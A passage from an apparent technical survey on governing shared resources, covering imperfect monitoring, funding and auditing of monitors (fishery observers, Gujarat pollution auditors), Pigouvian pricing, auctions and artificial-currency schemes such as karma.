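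In the simplest example, two users share a resource. If one has it to itself, that user gets a payoff of B and the other gets 0. If both use it, each gets b, which is less than half of B. If both hold back, their joint payoff is also below B, so taking turns is most efficient. Let B be 10 and b be 1. The good signal appears with probability 0.8 when one user has the resource alone and 0.4 when both use it.

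Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, each user is currently due an average payoff of 5, and it is user 2's turn. Their method adjusts what the users are due after each signal:

| Signal | User 1 (yielded) | User 2 (used the resource) |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.375 | 3.625 |
| Bad | 5.75 | 4.25 |

User 1 could gain 1 by using the resource out of turn. That would make the bad signal 40 percentage points more likely, and a bad signal lowers user 1's future average by 0.625, so the expected reduction is 0.25 per step. At this discount factor, all future steps together are worth four times as much as the present one, so user 1's expected loss is 1, the same as its gain.

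The two payoffs in each row add up to 10, so whatever user 1 loses after a bad signal goes to user 2 and nothing is wasted. The authority doesn't have to work out who cheated, because user 2 already had the resource and only user 1 had a motive to cheat. When both comply, the bad signal still appears in 20% of steps, but the slightly larger reward after each good signal makes up for this on average.

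Noise has a cost here too, though it takes another form. Each user must always have enough future turns to lose, which limits how unequal the shares can be and how impatient the users can be. van der Schaar and colleagues give exact formulas for both limits. In the example, they depend on how often the good signal appears when both use the resource:

| Chance of a good signal when both use it | Lowest average each user can have | Lowest discount factor |
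|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | no efficient equilibrium | none |

Above the lowest discount factor, more patience adds no efficient outcomes. These thresholds are far below the 0.9999 at which the formula for CA3NONY gave a guarantee of 95%, but the problems are different. CA3NONY's agents have to find their turns by trial and error, whereas the users here can calculate theirs because they know the payoffs, the error rates and the discount factor.

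The method also requires that simultaneous use be clearly worse than taking turns. It would not help the two users with the gatekeeper, who do best when both use a little of the resource at the same time. It is better suited to radio users who interfere strongly with one another. *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Among Repeatedly Interacting Selfish Users With Imperfect Monitoring* (Xiao and van der Schaar, 2012) considers users who receive only an error-prone signal of whether total interference exceeded a limit. Under strong interference, the paper's policy outperformed policies in which everyone transmits at constant power.

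*Repeated Games With Intervention* (Xiao, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) shows that adding an intervention device to a repeated game can further reduce the patience required of agents. However, its model assumes perfect observation, so it leaves out the losses from false alarms.

### Better sensors or milder sanctions

A perfect sensor could add at most the gap between the best result and the ceiling. With the gatekeeper, a sensor that measured each user's choice directly would add 0.32 per user at p = 0.90, 0.28 at 0.94 and only 0.03 at 0.96. In the five-user example, it would add about 3.6 packets per period. If the sensor costs more than the gain is worth, the authority should accept some false alarms.

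The authority should still punish no more than deterrence requires, since anything beyond that is pure loss. How to cut back depends on where the errors come from. If the authority sees use accurately but agents sometimes slip, small excesses are probably accidents that do little harm, which favours punishing in proportion to the excess. If the signal is noisy, the authority does better to punish fully after the most incriminating signals and not at all after the others. In the five-user example, a test with no idle slots is about 270 times as likely with one defector as with none, while a test with three idle slots is only 1.7 times as likely. Punishing mildly after both signals would therefore hit many more innocent users for the same deterrent effect.

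### Individual or aggregate signals

A signal about total use, like the gauge on the shared tank, cannot identify the offender. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) notes the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma when there are only two signals. The turn-shifting scheme avoids this problem by leaving only one user with a motive to cheat. With more users, everyone who should have yielded is a suspect, and all of them must be punished.

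van der Schaar and colleagues examine this choice in a contest for a prize. The operator always knows who won, but can announce either the winner's name or only that somebody won. Withholding the name protects privacy, but naming the winner helps to expose a player who competed out of turn, so the punishment can fall on that player. In their two-player calculations, naming the winner always supports a wider range of efficient outcomes. At some levels of interference between the players, it is the only way to support any.

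Individual information matters more as the group grows. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study groups in which each player is observed with independent noise. They prove that cooperation is impossible when the information that monitoring can carry per player is much smaller than the discount rate. A gauge that shows only "too high" or "normal" carries at most one bit per step, however many agents it covers. For 10,000 agents, that is 0.0001 bits each, about a hundredth of the discount rate when the discount factor is 0.99. The authority does not have to watch everyone all the time, though. A 2023 version of the paper names random monitoring, in which each player is equally likely to be observed, as a case where cooperation is possible with enough information per player.

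Large groups are also likely to include a few agents that will defect whatever the rules are. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation among the rest then depends on being able to punish defectors more severely than everyone else. Otherwise the rest may as well defect too, as with the shared tank.

### Recognising false alarms in the records

To interpret its sanction records, an authority needs to know how often it would impose sanctions if everyone complied. In the five-user example, the device would jam the channel in about 11% of periods of full compliance and in 94% of periods with one defector. If the records show jamming in 15% of periods, and there is never more than one defector at a time, someone defected in about 5% of periods. About 69% of the jammed periods contained no violation.

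A short record can mislead. If everyone complies for 100 periods, the device will jam about 11 of them on average, and 15 would not be unusual. Over 1,000 periods, 150 jammed periods would be very unlikely unless somebody had cheated.

The strength of the evidence behind each sanction also helps identify false alarms, which tend to cluster near the threshold. In the example, two-thirds of false alarms come from tests with exactly three idle slots, the weakest evidence that triggers jamming, compared with 13% of sanctions in periods with a defector. An authority that doesn't know its false-alarm rate can estimate it by running compliant agents of its own. It can also check whether sanctions rise when measurements get noisier, as when bad weather affects a radio link, while demand for the resource stays the same.

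An authority may still need sanctions even when nearly all of them are false alarms. When deterrence works perfectly, nobody cheats, so every sanction is a mistake. If the device in the example stopped imposing sanctions after tests with three idle slots, the false-alarm rate would fall from 11% to 4%. But a defector would then get 0.107 packets per slot, compared with 0.079 for a compliant user, so users would again gain by cheating.

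## Paying for monitoring and keeping the monitor honest

Inspections use money, time or some of the resource itself, and somebody has to supply these. Who pays the monitors can also affect their honesty, because they have a reason to please whoever hires and pays them.

### Who can pay

There are four main candidates:

- The operator of the resource, such as a port or a network company, can pay out of its general income. Monitoring then competes with everything else the operator spends money on.
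- All users can pay a fee, either per use or in proportion to what they take.
- Violators can pay through their fines.
- The authority can take part of the shared resource, such as some of the water in a tank, and use it to pay for inspections.

Fines raise no money for monitoring if they deter every violation, even though making violators pay seems fairest. Suppose agents use a resource 10,000 times a day and the authority inspects 25% of those uses at a cost of 0.1 each, or 250 a day. A violation gains an agent 1, so a fine of 4 is enough to deter it. If the fine works, the authority spends 250 a day and collects nothing. To break even, it would have to collect about 62 fines a day, which at this inspection rate takes 250 violations, or 2.5% of all uses. In general, the break-even violation rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the fine. A larger fine lowers that rate, but it also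 further discourages the violations that would fund the inspections.

Fines can also reward an authority for its own mistakes. If 5% of inspections of compliant agents end in a wrongful fine, the authority issues 125 fines a day, worth 500, even when every agent complies. That is twice the cost of the inspections, and the authority would lose this income if it bought a better sensor.

A fee on all users brings in money whether or not anyone cheats, which helps an authority keep its promise to inspect. In the earlier inspection game, a fee of slightly more than 0.2 per use would pay for enough inspections to secure compliance. If the authority may spend the money only on inspections, it is less tempted to stop inspecting when it finds no cheating. The fee has to be compulsory, since a user that didn't pay would benefit just as much from the good behaviour of others.

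US law requires the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) to charge fees of this kind in fisheries where the government gives some users exclusive shares of the catch. The fees are for running these programmes, for their data and for enforcement, according to NMFS's *Pacific Coast Groundfish Trawl Rationalization Program 2025 Cost Recovery Annual Report* (2025). For 2026, NMFS (2025) set the fee in the Pacific Coast groundfish trawl fishery at 3.0% for the programme with individual quotas and 0.3% for a cooperative of vessels that process their own catch.

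### Paying from the shared pool

A group can fund inspections with the shared resource instead of money, but each inspection then leaves less to share. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis simulated groups of software agents facing this trade-off. The agents' rules came from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed shared resources for a long time.

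In the simulation, 100 members draw on a pool that holds up to 10,000 units and refills at a rate that changes every 50 steps. Each member requests an average of 50 units in 90% of steps, so normal demand is about 4,500 units per step. Checking a member uses 50 units from the pool. Light monitoring checks 1% of members per step, which takes about 1% of normal demand, and heavy monitoring checks 10%, which takes about 11%. Cheating members can take up to 20% more than their allocation, and the group expels them the first time it catches them. There are also 20 outsiders, half of whom take from the pool illegally.

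The next table shows how much the agents obtained over the life of the group, in thousands of units. The theoretical maximum was 2,002.

| | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Heavy monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members comply | 1,987 | 1,829 | 405 |
| Half the members cheat | 606 | 734 | 1,306 |

When everyone complied, light monitoring reduced the total by 8% and heavy monitoring reduced it by 80%. All 100 groups with heavy monitoring ran out of resources before step 150. A cost of 11% of demand seems too small to cause this alone. This probably happens because members may share out nearly everything when the pool is low, and the group subtracts the cost of monitoring only afterwards. If that takes the pool below zero, the group ends. Setting the monitoring budget aside before sharing out the rest would probably prevent many of these failures.

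When half the members cheated, heavy monitoring more than doubled the total. Without monitoring, every group had exhausted its pool by step 160. With heavy monitoring, 30% had done so by step 175, and no others did later. Light monitoring caught too few cheats, and all the groups eventually failed.

A designer usually doesn't know which kind of population to expect. If these two were the only possibilities, the table's figures imply that no monitoring would be best when the chance of the cheating population was below 55%, light monitoring between 55% and 71%, and heavy monitoring above 71%. These thresholds are probably too high for agents that respond to incentives, because monitoring in these runs worked mainly by removing cheats. Light monitoring is worth more if the prospect of inspection also deters them.

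The group's response to its findings also mattered. In another experiment, half the members cheated and 5% took the wrong amount by accident. The total was 765 without monitoring and 1,000 with monitoring and immediate expulsion. It rose to 1,537 when the group suspended offenders for increasing periods before expelling them, and to 1,581 when offenders could also appeal. Milder sanctions added more than twice as much as monitoring had, mainly because the group kept members that had made mistakes or could still change their behaviour.

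Some American scallop boats pay for monitoring from the shared catch. According to the *2026 Atlantic Sea Scallop Observer Compensation Rate Calculation Summary* from NOAA Fisheries (also called NMFS), an observer costs a boat about $814 a day. To cover this, the boat may land extra scallops from an amount set aside for monitoring. A boat with an individual quota gets 200 extra pounds for the first 24 hours. At the assumed price, these are worth $3,942, nearly five times the observer's daily cost. The agency wants a margin in case prices or catches fall, but warns that too much extra revenue could change how the fleet behaves. With a margin this large, a boat may prefer trips with an observer to trips without one.

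### Users who check one another

Earlier, Fagundes and colleagues had looked for conditions under which fines could pay for monitoring while violations stayed at a tolerable level. In *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) designed a scheme for systems that cannot collect fines, in which the users do the inspecting themselves. The scheme extends their work on the website where users post content, and it pays users for inspecting with tokens they need for posting.

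Suppose first that all violations are accidental and that a known fraction b of posts break the rules. Each post then goes through the following steps:

1. The user who wants to post gives one token to a randomly chosen user whose balance is below a maximum.
2. All other users with fewer than k tokens volunteer to check the post, and the system picks one of them at random.
3. If the post is acceptable, it appears on the website and the checker gets nothing.
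4. If it breaks the rules, the system discards it, and a randomly chosen user with at least 1/b tokens gives the checker 1/b tokens.

If 20% of posts are bad, the reward for finding one is five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of a post. The tokens only move between users, so their total number stays the same. This matters because users with plenty of tokens have no reason to check, and users with none cannot post. A random user pays the reward instead of the offender. Since violations are accidental and equally likely for everyone, each user pays the same on average as they would if offenders paid.

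Users volunteer to check posts only when they have fewer than a threshold of k tokens. A user with few tokens risks missing a chance to post, so earning another is worth the effort of a check. A user with many tokens would not spend another for a long time, so its discounted value is less than that effort. Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough users and they are patient enough, there is a threshold at which no user can gain more than a negligible amount by behaving differently. Users then check every post, so enforcement is perfect. However, a threshold of zero is also an equilibrium, in which nobody checks anything, everyone posts freely, and no user gains by volunteering. The operator therefore has to announce the threshold it wants and get enough users to follow it.

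Perfect enforcement is not always worth the effort. If a post is worth 1 to its author, each check lowers the checker's payoff by α, and a fraction b of posts break the rules, then monitoring increases the total benefit only if the harm from each published violation exceeds 1 + α/b. The 1 is the author's loss when the system discards the post, and α/b is the checkers' loss from the checks needed, on average, to find one violation. With α = 0.1, the harm has to exceed 1.5 if 20% of posts break the rules, but 11 if only 1% do.

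Perfect enforcement is impossible when users break the rules deliberately, as explained earlier, so the scheme aims for a small violation rate β* and pays 1/β* tokens for each violation found. If a bad post is worth κ to its author and the observed violation rate is β, the system checks a fraction 1 − β*/(βκ) of posts. For example, if κ is 2 and β* is 2%, then at the target rate the system checks half of all posts and pays 50 tokens for each violation found. The other half of the bad posts go unchecked, so 1% of all submissions are violations that appear on the website. If the violation rate rises to 4%, the system checks 75% of posts, and users no longer gain from posting bad content. If the rate falls to 1%, it checks nothing until users start cheating again.

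The designer can set the target as low as they like, but a low target makes the rewards large and rare. At a target of 0.1%, each violation found earns 1,000 tokens. If 1,000 users have two tokens each on average, at most two of them could have enough to pay that. Alechina and colleagues also simulated a version in which several users each contribute one token to the reward. The distribution of tokens remained stable, although more users had none.

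In the main simulations, 20% of posts were bad, the threshold was five and there were two tokens per user. With 1,000 users, the tokens came close to the predicted distribution after about five rounds per user, even from a very unequal start. With 100 users, the deviations were about ten times larger. All the simulated users followed the threshold rule, so the simulations show how tokens circulate but do not test whether real users would choose to follow it.

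### Tokens or a dedicated authority

The scheme costs the operator nothing, but users still have to do the checking. If a check costs 0.1 and users check half of all posts, they spend an average of 0.05 per post, which is the fee a dedicated inspector with the same costs would need. Tokens are therefore most useful where the operator can't collect money or where users can check more cheaply than a specialist.

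The token scheme also partly solves the trust problem. A checker earns a reward only by presenting evidence that anyone can verify almost immediately, so it can't profit from making a false accusation or from reporting no violations without checking. A copied photograph provides such evidence, but a stray radio transmission usually doesn't unless the devices sign their messages and somebody records them.

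Friends might still overlook one another's violations, but choosing checkers at random makes this unlikely in a large system. If ten of 1,000 users are friends, a post by one of them has about a 0.9% chance of being checked by another. With two independent checkers, the chance that both are friends is below 0.01%. Among 16 users, a member of a group of four friends would get a friend as checker about a fifth of the time.

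The scheme also works only for rules that forbid a single action. To enforce a quota, a checker would need a shared record of usage, which a dedicated authority already keeps. On a Wi-Fi network, having the access point count usage may well take fewer resources than organising a market in checks.

### Observers on fishing boats off Alaska

The largest fishery observer programme in the United States covers nearly 1,000 vessels that catch halibut and groundfish, such as cod, pollock and sablefish, off Alaska. Its observers and cameras record what the vessels catch and discard, and NMFS uses the data to keep catches within their limits. The programme has two parts, each funded differently. The figures below are for 2024 and come from NMFS's *North Pacific Observer Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), except the fee rate, which is in NMFS's *2026 Annual Deployment Plan for Observers and Electronic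 Monitoring* (2026).

| | Full coverage | Partial coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Trips monitored | every trip | a random sample |
| Who arranges the observer | the owner of the vessel or plant | a company under contract to NMFS |
| Who pays | the owner | all vessels in this part, through a fee of 1.65% of the value of their landings, plus federal funds |
| Observer days invoiced | 26,953 | 2,325 |
| Total cost of observers | $10.9 million | $3.8 million |
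| Cost per day | $405 | $1,638 |

A day of partial coverage costs four times as much as a day of full coverage. Travel probably explains much of the difference, because the figure includes it and observers have to reach randomly selected trips leaving from ports all over Alaska.

The fee raised $3.5 million in 2024, less than the observers alone cost. The 2026 budget is $4.75 million, including federal funds, and must also pay for cameras. The fee depends on the value of the catch, so NMFS adjusts the number of monitored trips to the money available. For vessels that use pots or hook-and-line gear in the Gulf of Alaska and carry human observers, the planned selection rate was 13% in 2024, 6% in 2025 and 10% in 2026. If a penalty were the only deterrent, it would have had to be about 8 times the gain from a violation in 2024 and 17 times in 2025. Vessels under 40 feet long are never selected.

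Complete coverage would be expensive. In 2024, observers went on 483 of the 2,638 trips in the groups that use human observers under partial coverage. At the same cost per trip, observing every trip would have cost roughly $20 million, nearly a tenth of the value of all landings on which the fee was paid.

Crews also seem to behave differently when they know an observer is coming. Among pot and hook-and-line vessels in the Gulf of Alaska, monitored trips were 10.4%, or 0.6 days, shorter than unmonitored ones. Across the partial-coverage fleet, operators cancelled 116 of the 840 trips selected for monitoring. For the same gear, they cancelled much more often when the trip required a human observer than when it required a camera. Cancelling only delayed the monitoring, because the system automatically selected the vessel's next trip.

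These differences do not prove that crews were hiding violations, since an observer takes up space and may delay departure. But NMFS cannot assume that unmonitored trips are like monitored ones, and a crew that knows it has no observer aboard can break the rules without fear of being seen by one. A camera that records every trip could solve the second problem if the authority chose which recordings to review only after the vessel returned.

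### Why a monitor might look away

A monitor can fail through bribery, laziness or favouritism. An agent facing a fine of 4 would pay a bribe of up to 4 to avoid it. If the monitor accepts 2, both are better off, and the agent pays only half the intended penalty. Higher fines make the problem worse. At a fine of 100, a corrupt monitor can demand far more than the agent gained from the violation, so the policy of rare inspections and severe penalties increases each inspector's temptation to take bribes.

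A lazy monitor can report that all is well without checking. This is hard to detect when most agents comply. If 99% of uses are within the rules, a monitor that checks none of them and reports no violations is still right about 99% of them.

Even without being bribed, a monitor may favour its friends by inspecting them less often, giving them advance notice of inspections or treating their violations as accidents. If the agents can choose their monitor, one that is strict with everyone may lose all its customers.

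### The auditors of Gujarat

Evidence from India shows how much the last of these problems can matter. In the state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to commission private auditors to measure their pollution for the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half stayed under the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

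- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, part of the auditors' pay depended on how accurate these repeat measurements showed them to be.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as if the auditors had chosen numbers that would pass.

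Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants responded to the more honest reporting by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

The experiment introduced the reforms as a package, so its results don't show how much each contributed. A designer who copies only the cheapest one, such as random assignment, can't assume the same result. Repeat measurements are also easier to take at a factory that pollutes every day than on a radio channel, where a transmission may last only a millisecond. To check a measurement of such a transmission, the authority would need a recording or a second sensor running at the same time.

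### Testing monitors with planted violations

Repeat measurements work less well when violations are rare, because a lazy monitor can report no violations without checking and nearly always match them. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes that the authority occasionally tell an agent in secret to break the rule, and reward the monitor for reporting it. The authority can then check the report against its own instructions to the agent.

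Suppose a monitor must earn at least 0.1 per check to make the effort worthwhile, and the authority tells agents to break the rules in 2% of the uses the monitor should check. A reward of 6 for each of these violations found is worth 0.12 per check on average, so the monitor is better off checking than reporting without looking that all is well. To stop it from reporting a violation every time, the authority can deduct 1 for each report against an agent told to comply. A monitor that always reported a violation without checking would then lose 0.86 per report on average.

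Planting fewer violations does less harm but requires larger rewards. At a rate of 1%, the reward has to exceed 10. The agents cannot comply all the time, because the authority tells some of them not to, but it can bring them as close to full compliance as it likes. Rahman calls this "virtual enforcement". The token scheme has the same trade-off between rare violations and large rewards, but its violators are users acting for their own benefit. With planted violations, the authority decides when they occur and can choose a moment when they do little harm, such as an otherwise idle slot.

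The test depends on secrecy. An agent told to break the rule could warn the monitor in return for part of the reward, and the monitor could then ignore everything else. An authority can reduce this risk by using its own test devices, if the monitor can't tell them from ordinary ones.

### Assignment, pay, re-checks and open logs

Random assignment prevents agents from shopping for a lenient monitor and makes suspicious patterns easier to recognise. If monitors find a violation in 10% of checks on average, a monitor who checks 50 randomly assigned uses has only a 0.5% chance of finding none. An authority with 200 such monitors should still expect about one clean record by chance, so it should investigate before dismissing anyone. If monitors choose their own cases, a clean record may just mean that they chose compliant users.

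Many fisheries still leave the choice of monitor to the fishers. In New England, groups of fishers known as sectors must contract with a monitoring company from an official list. NOAA Fisheries' *Approved At-Sea Monitoring and Electronic Monitoring Providers for Groundfish Sectors* lists nine companies for 2026. Approval can exclude incompetent companies, but those on the list still compete for the business of the people they monitor. Owners under full coverage in Alaska also hire their observers from one of three approved companies. These observers do not necessarily misreport, and NMFS trains and briefs them itself. But the Gujarat results are a good reason to collect the same money as a fee and let the authority assign the monitors.

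To deter bribery, a monitor's expected loss from hiding a violation must be larger than the bribe. If the authority re-checks 10% of reports and dismisses a monitor that hid a violation, the job must be worth more than 40 above the monitor's next best option to outweigh a bribe of 4. For a bribe of 100, the difference must be more than 1,000. The authority can instead re-check more often or hold a deposit from the monitor. As with inspections of users, it should choose which reports to re-check only after the monitor has submitted them.

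This leaves the question of who checks the re-checkers. One of Ostrom's principles, which Pitt and colleagues built into their simulation, is that monitors should be users themselves or accountable to the users. An open log makes this practical, because users who lose out when others exceed their quotas can search it for violations that the authority missed or ignored. The log also exposes everyone's pattern of use, so an authority may prefer to identify users by account number instead of by name.

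Users also need a way to agree on what the log contains. In the token scheme, all users can keep copies of everyone's balance and compare them, and the system stops if any two copies differ. This prevents any group from stealing tokens by altering the record, but it lets a single saboteur halt the system by lying about the record. Alechina and colleagues point to established methods for reaching agreement even when some users lie. These work if fewer than a third of the users are malicious, or with any number of malicious users if everyone can sign messages cryptographically.

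A log should cover the monitor's work as well as the users' behaviour. NMFS publishes the share of trips it planned to monitor in each part of the Alaskan fleet and the share it actually monitored. In 2024 it planned to monitor 74% of trips by pot and hook-and-line vessels with cameras in the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands, but monitored 49%. The organisation that reviews the video had temporarily lost a third of its reviewers, and 48 trips in the wider camera programme were still awaiting review at the end of the year. The vessels had carried their cameras as required, so counting cameras would not have revealed the shortfall.

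## Charging for access instead

An authority can also let agents use as much of a resource as they like and charge them for it. It still has to record how much each agent uses, but it no longer has to decide how much each may have.

### A price equal to the harm

Agents overuse a shared resource because they consider their own benefit and ignore the harm their use does to others. Making each agent pay for that harm gives it a reason to weigh the harm against the benefit. Economists call such a payment a Pigouvian charge, after Arthur Pigou.

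In the earlier example, two users share a service whose quality is 12 minus their total use, and each user's payoff is the quality times its own use. They do best with 3 units each, for a payoff of 18 each, but without an authority they end up using 4 units each, for a payoff of 16. When both use 3 units, one more unit from either lowers the quality by 1, so the other user loses 3. The right price is therefore 3 per unit. A user that went from 3 units to 4.5 would still gain 2.25 in service, as before, but would now pay an extra 4.5 in charges.

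At that price each user pays 9 and is left with 9, which is less than the 16 it had with no authority. The scheme benefits the users only if the money comes back to them or pays for something they want. A fixed rebate of 9 each brings both users to 18.

A user's rebate must not depend on what that user paid. If the two users split the revenue equally, each gets back half of its own payments, so the real price is only 1.5. Each then uses 3.5 units and gets 17.5. The authority can avoid this by giving each user what the other paid. With a thousand users, an equal split works almost as well, since each gets back only a thousandth of its own payments.

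### What a price reveals

In the earlier four-round example, A's urgencies were 1, 1, 9 and 9 and B's were 9, 9, 1 and 1. Strict alternation gave a total benefit of 20. If the authority instead charges 5 per access, in the same units as urgency, each agent pays only in its two urgent rounds and the total benefit is 36. This matches the all-knowing dictator's total without the authority asking anyone about urgency.

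The authority must choose a suitable price. Above 9, neither agent uses the resource, and below 1, both want it every time. An auction can set the price instead. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a slot is worth 9 to A and 4 to B, A wins and pays 4, which is the benefit B loses by not getting the slot. Neither can gain by misstating its value, because an agent's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Elokda and colleagues cite the general form of this auction, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, as a well-known case where truthful bidding is best and the allocation is efficient.

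### Keeping the resource or paying for turns

A price can also reduce the collisions that occur while identical agents work out who goes first. *Symmetric Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) compares two conventions. Under the "bourgeois" convention, the first agent to get a resource alone keeps it for good. Under the "market" convention, agents pay for each successful access and use a shared signal to take turns.

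They measure efficiency by the price of anonymity. This is the highest total payoff of any equilibrium, including those that give each agent its own role, divided by the expected total payoff when identical agents must all start with the same strategy. A value of 1 means this requirement doesn't reduce the total payoff.

Suppose two agents want one resource, a collision costs each of them 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. A resource in constant use is then worth 10. Under the bourgeois convention, the winner gets all of it and the loser gets nothing. As in the one-step game, trying must pay exactly what yielding pays, which is 0. If the other agent tries with probability p, the condition is

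(1 − p) · 10 − p · 1 = 0, which gives p = 10/11.

The agents collide 83% of the time, and the resulting losses use up the whole value of the prize. The price of anonymity is 10 divided by 0, which is infinite.

Under the market convention, the agents alternate once one of them has won, so losing the first contest matters much less. The same kind of calculation, with the value of trying again included, gives the second column:

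| | Winner keeps it | Agents pay and alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's payoff | 10 | 5.3 |
| Loser's payoff | 0 | 4.7 |
| Chance that each agent tries | 91% | 43% |
| Expected total payoff | 0 | 8.4 |
| Price of anonymity | infinite | 1.2 |

(Cigler and Faltings's formulas have no separate term for the fee, so an access has to be worth 1 after payment.)

The bourgeois convention's price of anonymity is infinite only when resources are scarce. With ten agents, a discount factor of 0.8 and a collision cost of 2, the paper's formula gives a positive payoff under this convention once there are eight resources. The market convention's price of anonymity can also be high. With six agents and three resources, it runs into the hundreds when agents are very impatient, but it is only about 1.7 to 2.6 at a discount factor of 0.9. An earlier version of the paper, *Symmetric Subgame Perfect Equilibria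 in Resource Allocation* (2012), describes finding the most efficient convention as an open problem.

The fee here has the same effect as the quota in CA3NONY, since each agent then wants only one access per cycle. But this works only if an agent values further accesses less than the first, and if one fee suits every agent. Suppose A's first two accesses in a cycle are worth 10 and 6, and B's are worth 4 and 2. To give them one access each, the fee would have to be above 6 to stop A's second access and below 4 to allow B's first. A fee of 5 gives both accesses to A, which is unequal but efficient, since the total value is 16 instead of 14.

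### When the rich outbid the needy

The most common objection to pricing is that B may have bid less because it had less money, not because it needed the resource less. Park and van der Schaar warn that charging for internet access favours users with high incomes, and Elokda and colleagues make the same point about taxi surge prices and road tolls. With tradable road permits, drivers who give way at least get paid, but wealthy drivers still get through more often.

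In the two-user example, suppose the price is $3 per unit and a dollar matters half as much to B as to A. B then reacts as if the price were $1.50. In equilibrium, B uses 4 units and A only 2.5. Their joint payoff from the service, before payments, is 35.75, almost the maximum of 36, so a designer who looked only at the total would see nothing wrong.

A rebate only partly helps A. If the authority uses the $19.50 it collects to pay each user a fixed $9.75, A receives $2.25 more than it pays, but B gets most of the service. The money and A's share of the service are together worth 16 to A, the same as A had when there was no authority.

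Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, gives a simple formula for when this matters. People differ in how much they need a good and, independently, in how much a dollar matters to them. The ideal allocation gives each person what they would buy if all incomes were equal. Weitzman measures how far a scheme misses that ideal by the average squared error:

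- Equal rations ignore differences in need, so their error is the variance of needs.
- A market price responds to need but also to income, so its error is the variance in purchases that income alone causes.

Suppose half the people need 7 units and half need 13, and there are 10 units per person. Equal rations leave everyone 3 units from their need, a squared error of 9. If differences in income move people's purchases 2 units away from their need, the market's squared error is 4 and the market does better. At 4 units away, the squared error is 16 and rationing does better. Rationing therefore suits goods that everyone needs in similar amounts and societies with unequal incomes. A higher market price also favours rationing, because income then matters more.

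The formula measures only how well the good reaches those who need it. Weitzman warns that what happens to the revenue might be the most relevant consideration. But he is sceptical of arguments that rely on compensation, which is "practically never paid".

*Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) includes the revenue in the calculation. The designer wants to help the people for whom a dollar matters most but cannot observe who they are. The designer sees only a public label, such as an income bracket, and what people are willing to pay. Selling below the market price and rationing the good can then be optimal for two reasons.

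The label may identify a group for whom a dollar is worth more than it is as public revenue. If the designer can't send that group money and everyone in it wants the good, giving some of the good away substitutes for cash. If the designer can make targeted cash payments, giving the good to everybody for free is never optimal.

The other reason can apply even when cash payments are possible. Within a group, a low bid may be strong evidence of poverty. The designer can then offer a choice between guaranteed access at a high price and a lottery for access at a low price. The people willing to pay most choose guaranteed access, so the discount goes mainly to those willing to pay less.

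Akbarpour and colleagues think neither reason applies to most goods. Market prices are best when bids mainly reflect taste, or when the revenue does more good than a discount would, which they expect when the users are corporations. The case for charging mobile phone companies for radio spectrum is therefore much stronger than the case for charging households for emergency care.

### Setting the price and collecting it

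To get both users in the example to choose 3 units, the authority would have to charge A $3 and B $6. It would need to know how each user values money relative to service, and B has an incentive to pretend to be poor.

An intervention device, which reduces the quality of service when total use is too high, avoids this problem because the punishment is in the same units as the benefit. The device therefore works the same way however much money a user has. The manager still has to know how much users gain from extra use to work out how strong the device must be.

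An authority that knows only the total it wants can find a price by trial and error, raising the price until total use falls to the target. In the example, a price of $4 cuts total use to 6 units and raises the joint payoff from the service to 36. But the split becomes more unequal, with 2 units for A and 4 for B.

Pricing has an advantage over jamming when observations are unreliable. If the authority charges the wrong user, the money has only moved to someone else and the authority can pay it back, but it can't recover the slots lost when it jams a channel by mistake.

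Charging for access does not remove the need for inspections, because the authority must still catch and penalise agents that use the resource without paying. Park and van der Schaar point out that an access fee also requires a secure and reliable way to process payments, which burdens both users and providers.

Prepayment solves this where the authority controls entry. Cha, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism design and equilibrium analysis of smart contract—mediated resource allocation*, propose putting both the price and its enforcement into a smart contract, a tamper-resistant program on a blockchain. The program can refuse a digital service to an account that has not paid, but it cannot stop a car from occupying a parking space, and it needs a reliable record of any use in the physical world.

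### Tokens instead of money

In Weitzman's formula, the market's error disappears if a dollar matters equally to everyone. An artificial currency is meant to bring that about by giving agents tokens they can spend only on access. Richer agents get no more tokens than anyone else, and the designer doesn't need an exchange rate between money and service.

CA3NONY's artificial cash is a currency of this kind, but its fixed fee only enforces the quota. The karma economy of Elokda and colleagues also lets agents bid, so they can spend more when their need is urgent. Suppose A has 12 karma and B has 8. A is in a hurry and bids 5, while B bids 2. A gets the resource and pays its bid, either to B or into a common pot:

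| | A's karma | B's karma | Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| A pays B | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| A pays into the pot | 7 | 8 | 5 |

The system later shares the pot among all agents. In a population of 100, for example, it could wait until the pot holds 100 karma and give each agent one. Under either rule, A has less karma to bid with next time, so A gives something up by claiming urgency even though no money changes hands.

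*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) extends the scheme to several resources at once. All winners of a resource pay the lowest winning bid. If four agents bid 9, 6, 5 and 2 for three parking spaces, the three highest bidders each get a space and pay 5.

### How well karma works

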